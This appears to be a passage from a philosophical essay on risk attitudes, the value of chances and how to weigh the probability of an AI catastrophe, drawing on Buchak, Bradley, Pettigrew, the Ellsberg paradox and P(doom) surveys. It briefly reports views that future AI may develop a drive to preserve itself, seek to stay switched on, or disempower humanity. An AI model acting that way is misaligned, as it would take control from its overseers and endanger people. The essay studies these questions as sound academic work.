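One test uses two coins. You know that the first is fair and the second has either two heads or two tails, but not which. You can win $10 if a coin lands heads. Your credence in heads should be one half for both, so on Buchak's theory both bets have the same value. In experiments with similar choices, people tend to prefer the known chance, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson and Bradley can explain this preference if each equal increase in the chance of winning is worth less to a person than the one before. A known half chance of the prize is then worth more than the average of the values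 of no chance and certainty. Some philosophers consider the preference irrational, and would count it in favour of Buchak's theory that the theory does not allow it.

The same test is awkward for anyone who uses Stefánsson and Bradley's theory to defend paying extra to remove the last of a risk. She must value the last percentage points of a chance more than the earlier ones, so she should prefer the unknown chance. The person who squares her chance of survival showed this preference earlier, when she chose a safety programme with an uncertain effect over one that was certain to cut the risk from 50% to 40%. A follower of Buchak with r(x) = x² would be indifferent between those programmes, because both give humanity a 60% probability of survival overall.

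Stefánsson and Bradley answer a similar problem about money. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people typically valued a 95% chance of $100 at only $78, which suggests that the last five percentage points matter a lot. Their answer is that the extra $22 may matter little to someone who already has $78, so the last few points could be worth less than earlier ones, as ambiguity aversion requires. This answer does not help someone who, starting with the same wealth, would pay more to cut a risk from 10% to zero than from 50% to 40%.

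Diamond's two patients are another test case. If it is equally good whichever patient gets the medicine, both results of tossing a coin for it have the same value, so no reweighting of probabilities can make the toss better than simply choosing a patient. The toss can be better on Stefánsson and Bradley's theory because each patient's chance of getting the medicine can itself have value.

The theories also differ about a gambler who maximises his expected winnings at the casino but takes no risks with his health. Stefánsson and Bradley's theory allows one person to have both attitudes, but Buchak's gives each person a single risk function. So if Buchak is right, we could use people's choices about money to work out how they should weigh a risk of extinction, but not if Stefánsson and Bradley are right.

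### Does aversion to risk favour preventing extinction?

Whether risk-averse people should care more than others about preventing extinction depends on the starting risk, even when survival and extinction are the only outcomes. With r(x) = x², raising the chance of survival from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 of the value at stake, compared with 0.1 if probabilities are valued linearly. A risk-averse pessimist would therefore give up less for that improvement than a linear valuer would.

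The answer can change completely if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew directs his argument at longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is the most urgent global priority. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works to end humanity painlessly. He measures value in years of extremely happy life, and his long futures contain 10 billion people for a billion years.

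| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Scored linearly, the happy future contributes 10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹⁴ to the value of the prospect, and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹². Lowering the probability of extinction makes both slightly more likely, so it does far more good than harm. Pettigrew puts the gain at about a billion units.

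Now let r(x) = x². The happy future gets a weight of (10⁻⁵)² = 10⁻¹⁰ and adds only 10⁹. The miserable future gets a weight of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)², or about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and subtracts 2 × 10¹². It now counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one. A gift to the Happy Future Fund makes the prospect worse by about 18 million units, so the donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation instead. Pettigrew gets the same ranking with r(x) = x^1.5, the attitude of someone who would swap an even chance of 100 new birds for a certain 35 or 36.

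The verdict reverses because risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which here is a billion years of misery rather than extinction. Extinction has almost no value, but it is the safe option because it rules out that misery. Pettigrew presents the argument as a puzzle about how risk should affect moral decisions, not as a recommendation to fund human extinction, and he admits that he does not know what to conclude from it.

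Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same under large changes to the probability of extinction and to the effect of the gift. It is more sensitive to the value and probability of the extreme futures. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. By his figures, a donor with r(x) = x^1.5 would return to the Happy Future Fund if this made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, but with r(x) = x^1.6 it would have to be about 8 times as valuable. And if the miserable future had a probability of one in a billion, even the donor who squares probabilities would want to prevent extinction, for the sake of the mediocre futures.

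The reversal also depends on how unlikely the happy future is, because squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. Suppose instead that a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100, and that a programme cuts the risk of extinction from 50% to 40%. The table shows how much value the programme adds if a fixed share of the futures in which humanity survives is miserable.

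| Share of surviving futures that are miserable | Gain on the linear score | Gain with r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 |
| One in ten | 8 | 7 |
| One in three | 3.3 | −0.6 |

So risk aversion can raise or lower the value of preventing extinction, or make prevention harmful. But a modest risk of misery is not enough to make prevention harmful when a good future is fairly likely.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that even someone who mainly wants to avoid a miserable future has better options than hastening extinction. She could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, replacing a miserable future with a good one is better than replacing it with extinction. In the middle row of the table, a programme that also kept the probability of misery at 5%, instead of letting it rise to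 6%, would gain 10 on either method.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about a quiet end. Too many people want children for humanity to die out voluntarily, and the realistic means are violent, such as weapons for a great-power war or a rush towards dangerous AI. These could leave people alive and miserable. An advanced AI, for example, might disempower humanity without killing everyone. This is a strong objection to the Quiet End Foundation, but it does not restore the linear value of preventing extinction, because a risk-averse person could still prefer to spend her money on something else.

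Another of their examples counts against the weighting itself. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. With r(x) = x², leaving one planet to its fate is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather that planet were dead. Humanity can go extinct now and leave the other planet to its fate, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilisation there too. Waiting might replace a prospect worth −2 with one worth 0, yet its risk-weighted value is only −100 + 0.7225 × 100 + 0.1225 × 100 = −15.5. This is because the possibility of a middling outcome lowers the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia. It is hard to see why a 50% chance of avoiding an unacceptable gamble should be worse than facing it for certain.

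### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The earlier gamble had a 90% chance of making humanity's future 20% better and a 10% chance of ending it. If the future is now worth 100, the gamble is worth 108 on the linear score and 0.81 × 120 = 97.2 with r(x) = x². An AI company might therefore want to take the gamble while most of the people it would endanger want to refuse, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities and values.

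Buchak holds that when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for an acquaintance, where it is fine to choose chocolate if most people prefer it, even though a sizeable minority would prefer vanilla. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a risk, she thinks we should not impose it on someone just because most people would accept it.

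Pettigrew agrees that caution deserves extra weight, and gives the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where one fall would badly injure them all. All eight value the summit and fear injury equally, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. But he finds Buchak's rule too strict, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person would refuse it. He says a government may build nuclear power stations although some reasonable people are cautious enough to oppose them. He would combine the attitudes of everyone affected only when somebody might be harmed, and would give more weight to the cautious. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, he suggests that even a donor who isn't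 risk-averse may have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the hikers show something simpler, that we should avoid imposing serious risks of harm on people who have not agreed to them. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who consents, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. They claim only that such a duty fits people's intuitions better, not that it exists. The duty would also count against the AI company's gamble without anyone having to work out humanity's average risk function.

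They also question why other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. If these attitudes are only personal judgements about how to pursue one's goals, we have little reason to adopt someone else's unless we are their legal proxy or elected representative. If the attitudes are part of what is good for a person, counting them conflicts with impartiality. Suppose one policy gives a woman a small benefit for certain and her neighbour a 1% chance of a large one. Another policy gives the woman a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing. Her neighbour gets the small benefit only in the 2% of cases where she does not, and never gets the large one.

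Both people may prefer the first policy, for the same reasons as in the Allais paradox. But under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other gets the small one, and a 99% chance that one person gets the small benefit and the other gets nothing. An impartial policymaker would see no difference between the policies, and could hardly justify charging a third person for the one that both prefer. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that a person's preferences about risk are not always a guide to what is good for her.

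Future people make the problem harder, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. Suppose you could have a child now who would be cautious, and who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would love risk and would certainly have a satisfactory life. If you have the first child, her caution implies that you should have waited, but if you wait, the second child's love of risk implies that you should have taken the gamble.

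We might avoid this by judging each option only by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with the example of a parent who can settle in a suburb and have a cautious child, or in a city centre and have a bold one. Either child would have an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life, but life in the suburb would be slightly better in both cases. Because the bold child values such gambles more, the proposal can favour the city, even though the child's life would be worse there. Mogensen similarly argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's interests both gives acceptable results when the population varies and fits a plausible ideal of respect for others' risk attitudes. Respect for others' caution therefore bears more clearly on risks to people now alive than on the value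 of the distant future.

### Aversion to making no difference

Donors sometimes say they fund poverty relief instead of work to prevent extinction because they are averse to risk. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, point out that this makes sense only if the donors mean risk in the difference they themselves make. Someone averse to risk in how well the world goes may draw the opposite conclusion.

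Suppose survival is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and humanity has an 80% chance of survival. A poverty grant would add 1 to the value of the world whatever happens later. A safety grant of the same size would raise the chance of survival to 82%. No real grant would do so much, but large numbers are easier to follow. The table compares what each grant is worth, using r(x) = x² for both kinds of aversion.

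| | Poverty grant | Safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 1 | 2 |
| Averse to risk in the total value of the world | 1 | 3.24 |
| Averse to risk in one's own difference | 1 | 0.04 |

For someone averse to risk in the total, the safety grant is worth 67.24 − 64 = 3.24, because it makes the worst outcome less likely. For someone averse to risk in the difference she makes, it is a gamble with a 2% chance of adding 100 and a 98% chance of adding nothing, so it is worth only 0.02² × 100 = 0.04. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Greaves makes the same point about actual work on extinction risk, where one person's contribution has a tiny chance of changing the outcome.

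Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They imagine a man who hears of a landslide and hopes it is severe, because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 would die instead of one. He seems to care more about his own part in the rescue than about the victims.

A donor with this attitude can also violate stochastic dominance when she is uncertain how good the world will be without her help. Suppose it will be worth either 100 or 105, with equal probability. One gift adds 4 in both cases, making the world worth 104 or 109. Another adds 10 if the world would have been worth 100 and nothing otherwise, making it worth 110 or 105. The second gift gives the world better prospects, since its worse outcome is 105 rather than 104 and its better outcome is 110 rather than 109. But a donor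 who applies r(x) = x² to the difference she makes gives the 0.5 chance of adding 10 a weight of only 0.25. She values the second gift at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and chooses the certain 4.

If many donors reweight probabilities this way, they can together achieve less of what they all want. Suppose there are ten possible vaccines, of which exactly one will work and add 50 units of value. Each of ten donors can fund a different vaccine or buy bed nets that add 4 units. Each donor gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.01, so they value funding a vaccine at 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. They therefore all buy nets and together add 40 units, when funding all ten vaccines would have added 50 for certain.

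*Better difference-making views*, an online essay, proposes several repairs. One is to sort the possible results from worst to best, then compare the worst case with a gift to the worst case without it, and the best to the best. The gift that produces 105 or 110 then adds 5 in both cases and beats a certain gain of 4. But sorting does not help the safety grant, which still looks like a 2% chance of adding 100. Greaves and colleagues leave open whether a donor may want to make a difference for some other reason, such as to give her own life more meaning. That might justify choosing the poverty grant, but it would not show that the safety grant does less for the world.

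## Is the probability of an AI catastrophe a chance or a degree of belief?

Stefánsson and Bradley explain in a footnote that they reject Linearity only for chances, not for credences. Jeffrey's theory of desire, which they use, already requires people to value credences linearly. Their argument therefore applies to AI only to the extent that the risk is a chance. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% may mean that the outcome is not yet determined, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. Or she may think that the outcome is already determined, and be 80% confident that humanity will survive.

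### When is one 20% better than another?

Alignment is the task of giving an AI goals compatible with human survival. Suppose that engineers will certainly achieve alignment if it is feasible, and that AI will certainly kill everyone if it is not. Whether alignment is feasible is a fact about engineering, like whether a bridge can carry a given load. A person with a 20% credence that alignment is infeasible then has a 20% credence in catastrophe, although she is sure that the chance of catastrophe is either zero or 100%.

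A linear valuer puts this prospect at 80 on the scale from 0 to 100, the same as a known 20% chance of catastrophe. Carol and Dan, whose valuations were described earlier, value the two differently. Carol values survival at 100 if humanity was never at risk and at 80 if it was, while Dan values a known chance of survival at 100 times its square root. Both value certain catastrophe at 0. A known 20% chance of catastrophe is therefore worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 to Carol and 100 × √0.8 ≈ 89.4 to Dan. If the 20% is instead a credence that alignment is infeasible, either humanity was never in danger or catastrophe is certain, so both value the prospect at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

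Carol would therefore rather be unsure whether humanity is safe or doomed, while Dan would rather face the known chance. Removing a known 20% chance of catastrophe is worth 36 to Carol and 10.6 to Dan. If the 20% is instead a credence about alignment, removing it is worth 20 to both, which is its linear score.

The same holds whenever someone's credence is divided between survival being certain and catastrophe being certain. Carol and Dan then both value a fall from 50% to 40% at 10, and they value a fall from 10% to zero the same. People who reject Linearity can therefore still agree with the linear score about risks of this kind.

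Most people's uncertainty probably lies somewhere in between. The table shows four states of mind that all give a 20% credence in catastrophe.

| What lies behind the 20% | Linear | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known 20% chance | 80 | 64 | 89.4 |
| Even credence in no risk and in a 40% chance | 80 | 74 | 88.7 |
| 10% credence in certain catastrophe, 90% in a chance of one in nine | 80 | 64 | 84.9 |
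| 20% credence in certain catastrophe, 80% in no risk | 80 | 80 | 80 |

These differences could lead Carol and Dan to terrible decisions, because each would choose an option that, by their own credences, makes extinction much more likely. Carol would rather have a 65% credence that humanity is perfectly safe and 35% that it is doomed than a known 80% chance of survival, because she values the prospects at 65 and 64. Dan would rather have a known 26% chance of survival than a 50% credence that humanity is safe and 50% that it is doomed, because he values them at 51 and 50.

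### The Ellsberg paradox

Many people treat known and unknown chances differently. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. Ellsberg conjectured that many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Later experiments have often found this pattern.

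No set of credences can explain both preferences if people care only about the money. Preferring a bet on red to a bet on black implies a higher credence in red. Adding yellow to both bets should not change which one people prefer, since a yellow ball would then pay the same on either. The preferences therefore violate the sure-thing principle.

Ellsberg thought that people dislike not knowing the probabilities. They know that a bet on red has a one-third chance of winning and a bet on "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, but the chances of the other bets depend on the unknown mix of black and yellow balls in the urn. Bradley (2015) argues instead, in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, that people value each further increase in the chance of a prize less than the one before.

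He uses a smaller urn, which holds one red ball and two others that are each black or yellow. The table shows the chance of winning each bet.

| Bet | Two black balls | One black, one yellow | Two yellow balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose a person has a credence of one third in each column, and let U(x) be the value to her of a chance x of winning. She averages over the columns, so if she prefers red to black, then

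U(1/3) > ⅓ · U(2/3) + ⅓ · U(1/3) + ⅓ · U(0).

Multiplying by three and rearranging gives

U(1/3) − U(0) > U(2/3) − U(1/3).

The first third of a chance is worth more to her than the next third. In the same way, preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that

U(2/3) − U(1/3) > U(1) − U(2/3),

so the last third is worth least of all.

Dan fits this description if he also values a chance of money in proportion to its square root. A one-third chance is worth 57.7 to him, a two-thirds chance 81.6 and certainty 100. He values the bet on red at 57.7 and the bet on black at (81.6 + 57.7 + 0)/3 = 46.4. He values "black or yellow" at 81.6 and "red or yellow" at (57.7 + 81.6 + 100)/3 = 79.8. He therefore has both of Ellsberg's preferences, although he weights his credences linearly.

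On Bradley's account, these preferences do not violate the sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball does not give the same outcome on both bets. If you bet on red and lose, you at least had a chance of winning, which you never had if you bet on black and the urn has no black balls. Bob's complaint about the watch was also that he never had a chance, and someone who accepts Chance Neutrality would have to reject that complaint.

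Decision theorists therefore have to give up linear valuation of chances, give up linear weighting of credences, or call Ellsberg's preferences irrational. Most have chosen one of the last two, but Bradley gives up linear valuation of chances.

### Tossing a coin for survival

If each increase in a chance is worth less than the one before, people will want to hedge their chances. In Bradley and Stefánsson, *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, a coin toss decides which colour to bet on. Suppose one urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour has an unknown chance of winning, but if a fair coin picks the colour, the chance is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. (Their own example has two urns, and as they describe it, the coin-toss bet is actually the one with an unknown chance.)

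Suppose there are two approaches to alignment, exactly one of which will work, and nobody has any idea which. If the people in charge pick one, humanity's chance of survival is either zero or 100%, and Dan values the prospect at 50. If they toss a coin, the chance is one half, and he values it at 70.7. He would give up a lot for the coin toss, although it doesn't make survival more likely. Unlike Diamond's toss between two patients, this one isn't fairer to anyone, because everyone lives or dies together.

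Once the coin has landed, Dan is again committed to one approach that will either certainly work or certainly fail, so he might be expected to want another toss, and then another. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people who value chances need not be inconsistent in this way, because their choices need not depend only on what can still happen. Dan can take into account that humanity has already had its fair chance. This makes his preferences consistent, but it does not explain why that past chance should be so valuable.

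### Gains, losses and the last of a risk

The Ellsberg preferences seem to make the last reductions in a risk the least valuable, which is the opposite of the certainty effect. A single attitude to chances that applies everywhere therefore cannot explain both findings.

It may not apply everywhere, however. Bradley considers a version of the Ellsberg paradox in which people stand to lose $100 instead of winning it. If they dislike missing information, they should still prefer the known chances. He reports that the evidence is sparse but mostly suggests that people prefer unknown chances of a loss. If so, by the same algebra as before, raising the chance of losing from zero to one third does more harm than raising it by a further third. Eliminating a one-third risk is then worth more than reducing a larger risk by the same amount, which agrees with the certainty effect.

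It is hard to say which pattern should apply to extinction, because a 20% risk of extinction is also an 80% chance of survival. Bradley suggests that the value of a change in someone's chances may depend on the chances they started with. Someone who thinks humanity was safe before AI might see the risk as a loss and care most about removing the last of it. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed, as Yudkowsky does, might see every percentage point of survival as a gain and care most about the first few. But if two people agree on all the facts and differ only in what they compare the present with, that difference is probably not a good reason for a government to spend more on one reduction than another, and experiments with $100 bets cannot settle whether it is.

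Bradley's account also predicts that the preference for known chances will disappear when people bet directly on what the urn contains. The economist Larry Epstein had proposed such bets, and argued that people should treat them like Ellsberg's. Bradley replies that the urn's contents determine whether a person wins these bets, so nobody's chance of winning depends on which bet they choose. A bet on whether alignment is feasible is similar, and people may badly want to know the answer without valuing a chance.

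### Does an AI catastrophe have a chance?

Bradley does not say exactly what chances are, but suggests that they may be frequencies or the tendencies that explain frequencies. He points out that people who believe in chances could have Ellsberg's preferences even if chances did not exist. But a person who pays to avoid a chance that does not exist is making a mistake.

Determinism is one reason to doubt that the probability of an AI catastrophe is a chance. If it is true, the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen. On the strictest view of chance, a catastrophe then already has a chance of zero or 100%, and any figure in between is a credence. Carol, Dan and the linear valuer would then agree about how much every risk reduction is worth. Physics may well involve real chance, and tiny random events such as radioactive decay could in time affect which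 companies succeed and who wins elections. But people who say that the risk is 20% are not estimating the effects of such events.

A defender of chances can reply that chances depend on how we describe a situation. A coin's exact speed and spin may settle how it lands, but if we leave these out of the description, heads has a chance of one half. In the same way, a catastrophe might have a 20% chance relative to the description "several companies are racing to build AI that is smarter than people, under weak regulation". But we can assign a chance to heads because people have tossed coins many times and about half the tosses have landed heads. We have no completed AI races from which to estimate how often they end in catastrophe.

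The chance also depends on how we describe the situation. It may rise to nearly 100% if we add that alignment is infeasible, or fall to almost zero if we add that alignment is easy. Carol would have to say which description decides whether survivors have lost the 20 points, and it is hard to see how she could. Treating chances as actual frequencies does not help either. AI can drive humanity extinct at most once, so in a class containing only our own case, the frequency is either zero or 100%.

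Even if an AI catastrophe has an objective chance, that chance changes over time, and Stefánsson and Bradley's theorem does not specify at which time the chance matters to the value of survival.

Suppose that in 2030 a company will choose between two designs for a powerful AI. The process is unpredictable and has an 80% chance of selecting the safe design. The other design would certainly kill everyone when the company switched it on in 2031. If Carol and Dan go by the chance in 2029, Carol values the prospect at 64 and Dan at 89.4. If they go by the chance just before the company switches the AI on, both value it at 80. Carol might use the chance at the moment when someone takes an avoidable risk, since that is when people wrong one another by being reckless. But dozens of companies and governments will make such decisions over many years, and the chance will be different each time.

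Some parts of AI risk are more plausibly matters of chance than others. A power cut during a critical test, or the result of a close vote on regulation, is a little like a coin toss. Whether a training method produces an AI with dangerous goals is more like a fact we have yet to discover.

### What people report when they give a probability

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, "P(doom)" is a subjective probability, and there is no standard method for calculating it. People's estimates depend on how soon they expect advanced AI, how difficult they think alignment is, and how well they expect governments to cope. People also disagree about what counts as doom, which may include extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

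Growiec and Prettner report estimates ranging from 0%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano put the figure at about 50%. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, have mentioned figures of about 10–25%. Growiec and Prettner decline to make their own prediction.

Surveys show a similar spread. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Someone who thinks one of these researchers is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean as her credence in catastrophe, and the mean is more than three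 times the median.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with various claims, but were not asked for probabilities. They fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

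The participants who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of all participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. This does not show that unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the rating questions.

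Even so, Field's results suggest that experts disagree mainly about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Suppose someone has an 80% credence that it will be a harmless tool and a 20% credence that it will be a deadly agent. This is close to the case in which alignment is either feasible or not, so the linear score is a good approximation for Dan and for most people who value chances non-linearly. It is not a good approximation for Carol, because even a 1% chance that a tool would cause a catastrophe would lower the value of survival by 20.

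### Asking the machines

Kauk also put the survey question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did. Newer models' answers varied even less but were not higher.

The models may agree because they all learned from text written by people, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasts or surveys. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements, and that "model outputs are not beliefs". If Kauk is right, the 10% is neither a chance nor a credence. Someone who already knows the surveys has little reason to change her mind because 241 models give similar answers.

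More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates might come from assessing the danger better, but they might also come from differences in training. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

Longer reasoning did widen the models' ranges. Kauk had asked each model for a probability and then for a range that it was 90% confident contained "the probability". This is an odd request if the probability is a degree of belief, since someone who is 10% confident in something usually knows how confident she is. It makes more sense if the model is estimating an objective chance, or if the range shows how much its answer might change with more evidence. People who attach a margin of error to their own P(doom) face the same question about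 what the margin measures.

### If the numbers are credences

The more the probabilities reflect ignorance of settled facts, the less Stefánsson and Bradley's objection affects the linear score. Such ignorance doesn't weaken the objection from Buchak's theory, because that theory reweights credences as well as known chances.

If these probabilities are credences, evidence can also lower them without making anyone safer. A convincing proof that alignment is feasible would be wonderful news, and it might cut someone's credence in catastrophe from 20% to zero. But she can't expect a study to lower her credence on average. If the study will settle the question, there is an 80% probability that her credence will fall to zero and a 20% probability that it will rise to 100%, which averages to the 20% she started with.

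The study reduces the risk only if people would act on bad news. It would be worth the full 20 points if they would give up building the AI after learning that alignment was infeasible, and would lose nothing else by doing so, but it would be worth nothing if they would build the AI anyway. For the linear score, a risk reduction is therefore the difference between the probability of catastrophe with a programme and without it, not the fall in anyone's estimate after reading a report.

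### If the numbers are too vague to multiply

Someone might instead doubt that we should put numbers on these credences at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an online essay, argues that nothing in the past is similar enough to an AI catastrophe for us to estimate its probability. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

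Some people try to get round this by dividing the problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers or a ban might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If it becomes extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% probability of failing, given that those before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If each probability is 90%, the risk is about 66%. Reasonable people could easily hold either view.

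The qualification about earlier failures matters because whatever makes people fail to ban AI, such as fierce competition between companies, may also make them careless about its goals. If the four safeguards always failed together, and each failed half the time, the risk would be 50% instead of 6.25%. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) discusses the limits of such "linear" models, which line up safeguards one after another, and distinguishes risk from uncertainty. (This sense of "linear" is unrelated to valuing probabilities linearly.) *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop, reports that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers that go into them. Most work describes several scenarios instead of modelling this uncertainty explicitly.

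The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that imprecise and disputed estimates are normal in risk management, and that we have to use them whenever doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. NASA didn't need to settle that disagreement to see that it should delay the launch. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, another online essay, also argues, without relying on a precise estimate, that we should take AI safety seriously.

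These arguments show that it would be wrong to treat an unknown risk as zero, but they do not settle how much we should give up to reduce it. Suppose all we can say is that the risk is between 5% and 50%. A programme that removes two percentage points is worth 2 on the linear score wherever in that range the risk lies. Someone who squares a known chance of survival would need to know the initial risk, because the same programme is worth about 2.0 to her if the risk starts at 50% and 3.8 if it starts at 5%. Not knowing the initial risk is therefore less of a problem for linear valuers. But it still matters if the programme instead removes a tenth of the risk, because its linear score could then be anything from 0.5 to 5. Whether the programme justifies a delay that lowers the score by 1 whatever happens would depend on where in the range the risk lies.

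Some decision theorists accept that a person may have a range of probabilities instead of a single credence. A cautious rule is to judge each option by the worst probability in its range. Under this rule, eliminating the last of a risk can be worth more than an equal reduction in a larger risk, even if nobody cares about chances for their own sake. Suppose every estimate could be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, except an estimate of zero, which we can be sure of. Cutting the risk from "about 50%" to "about 40%" lowers the worst case by 10 points, from 60% to 50%, while cutting it from "about 10%" to zero lowers the worst case by 20 points, from 20% to zero.

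The second cut is worth more here because it also removes the doubt about how large the risk is. But people get this benefit only if they are sure the risk is zero. A new safety technique could hardly make them that sure, but never building the dangerous system might. Even that would remove only the risk from AI. If advanced AI could have prevented pandemics or wars, giving it up would leave those risks higher, by an amount that is just as hard to estimate.
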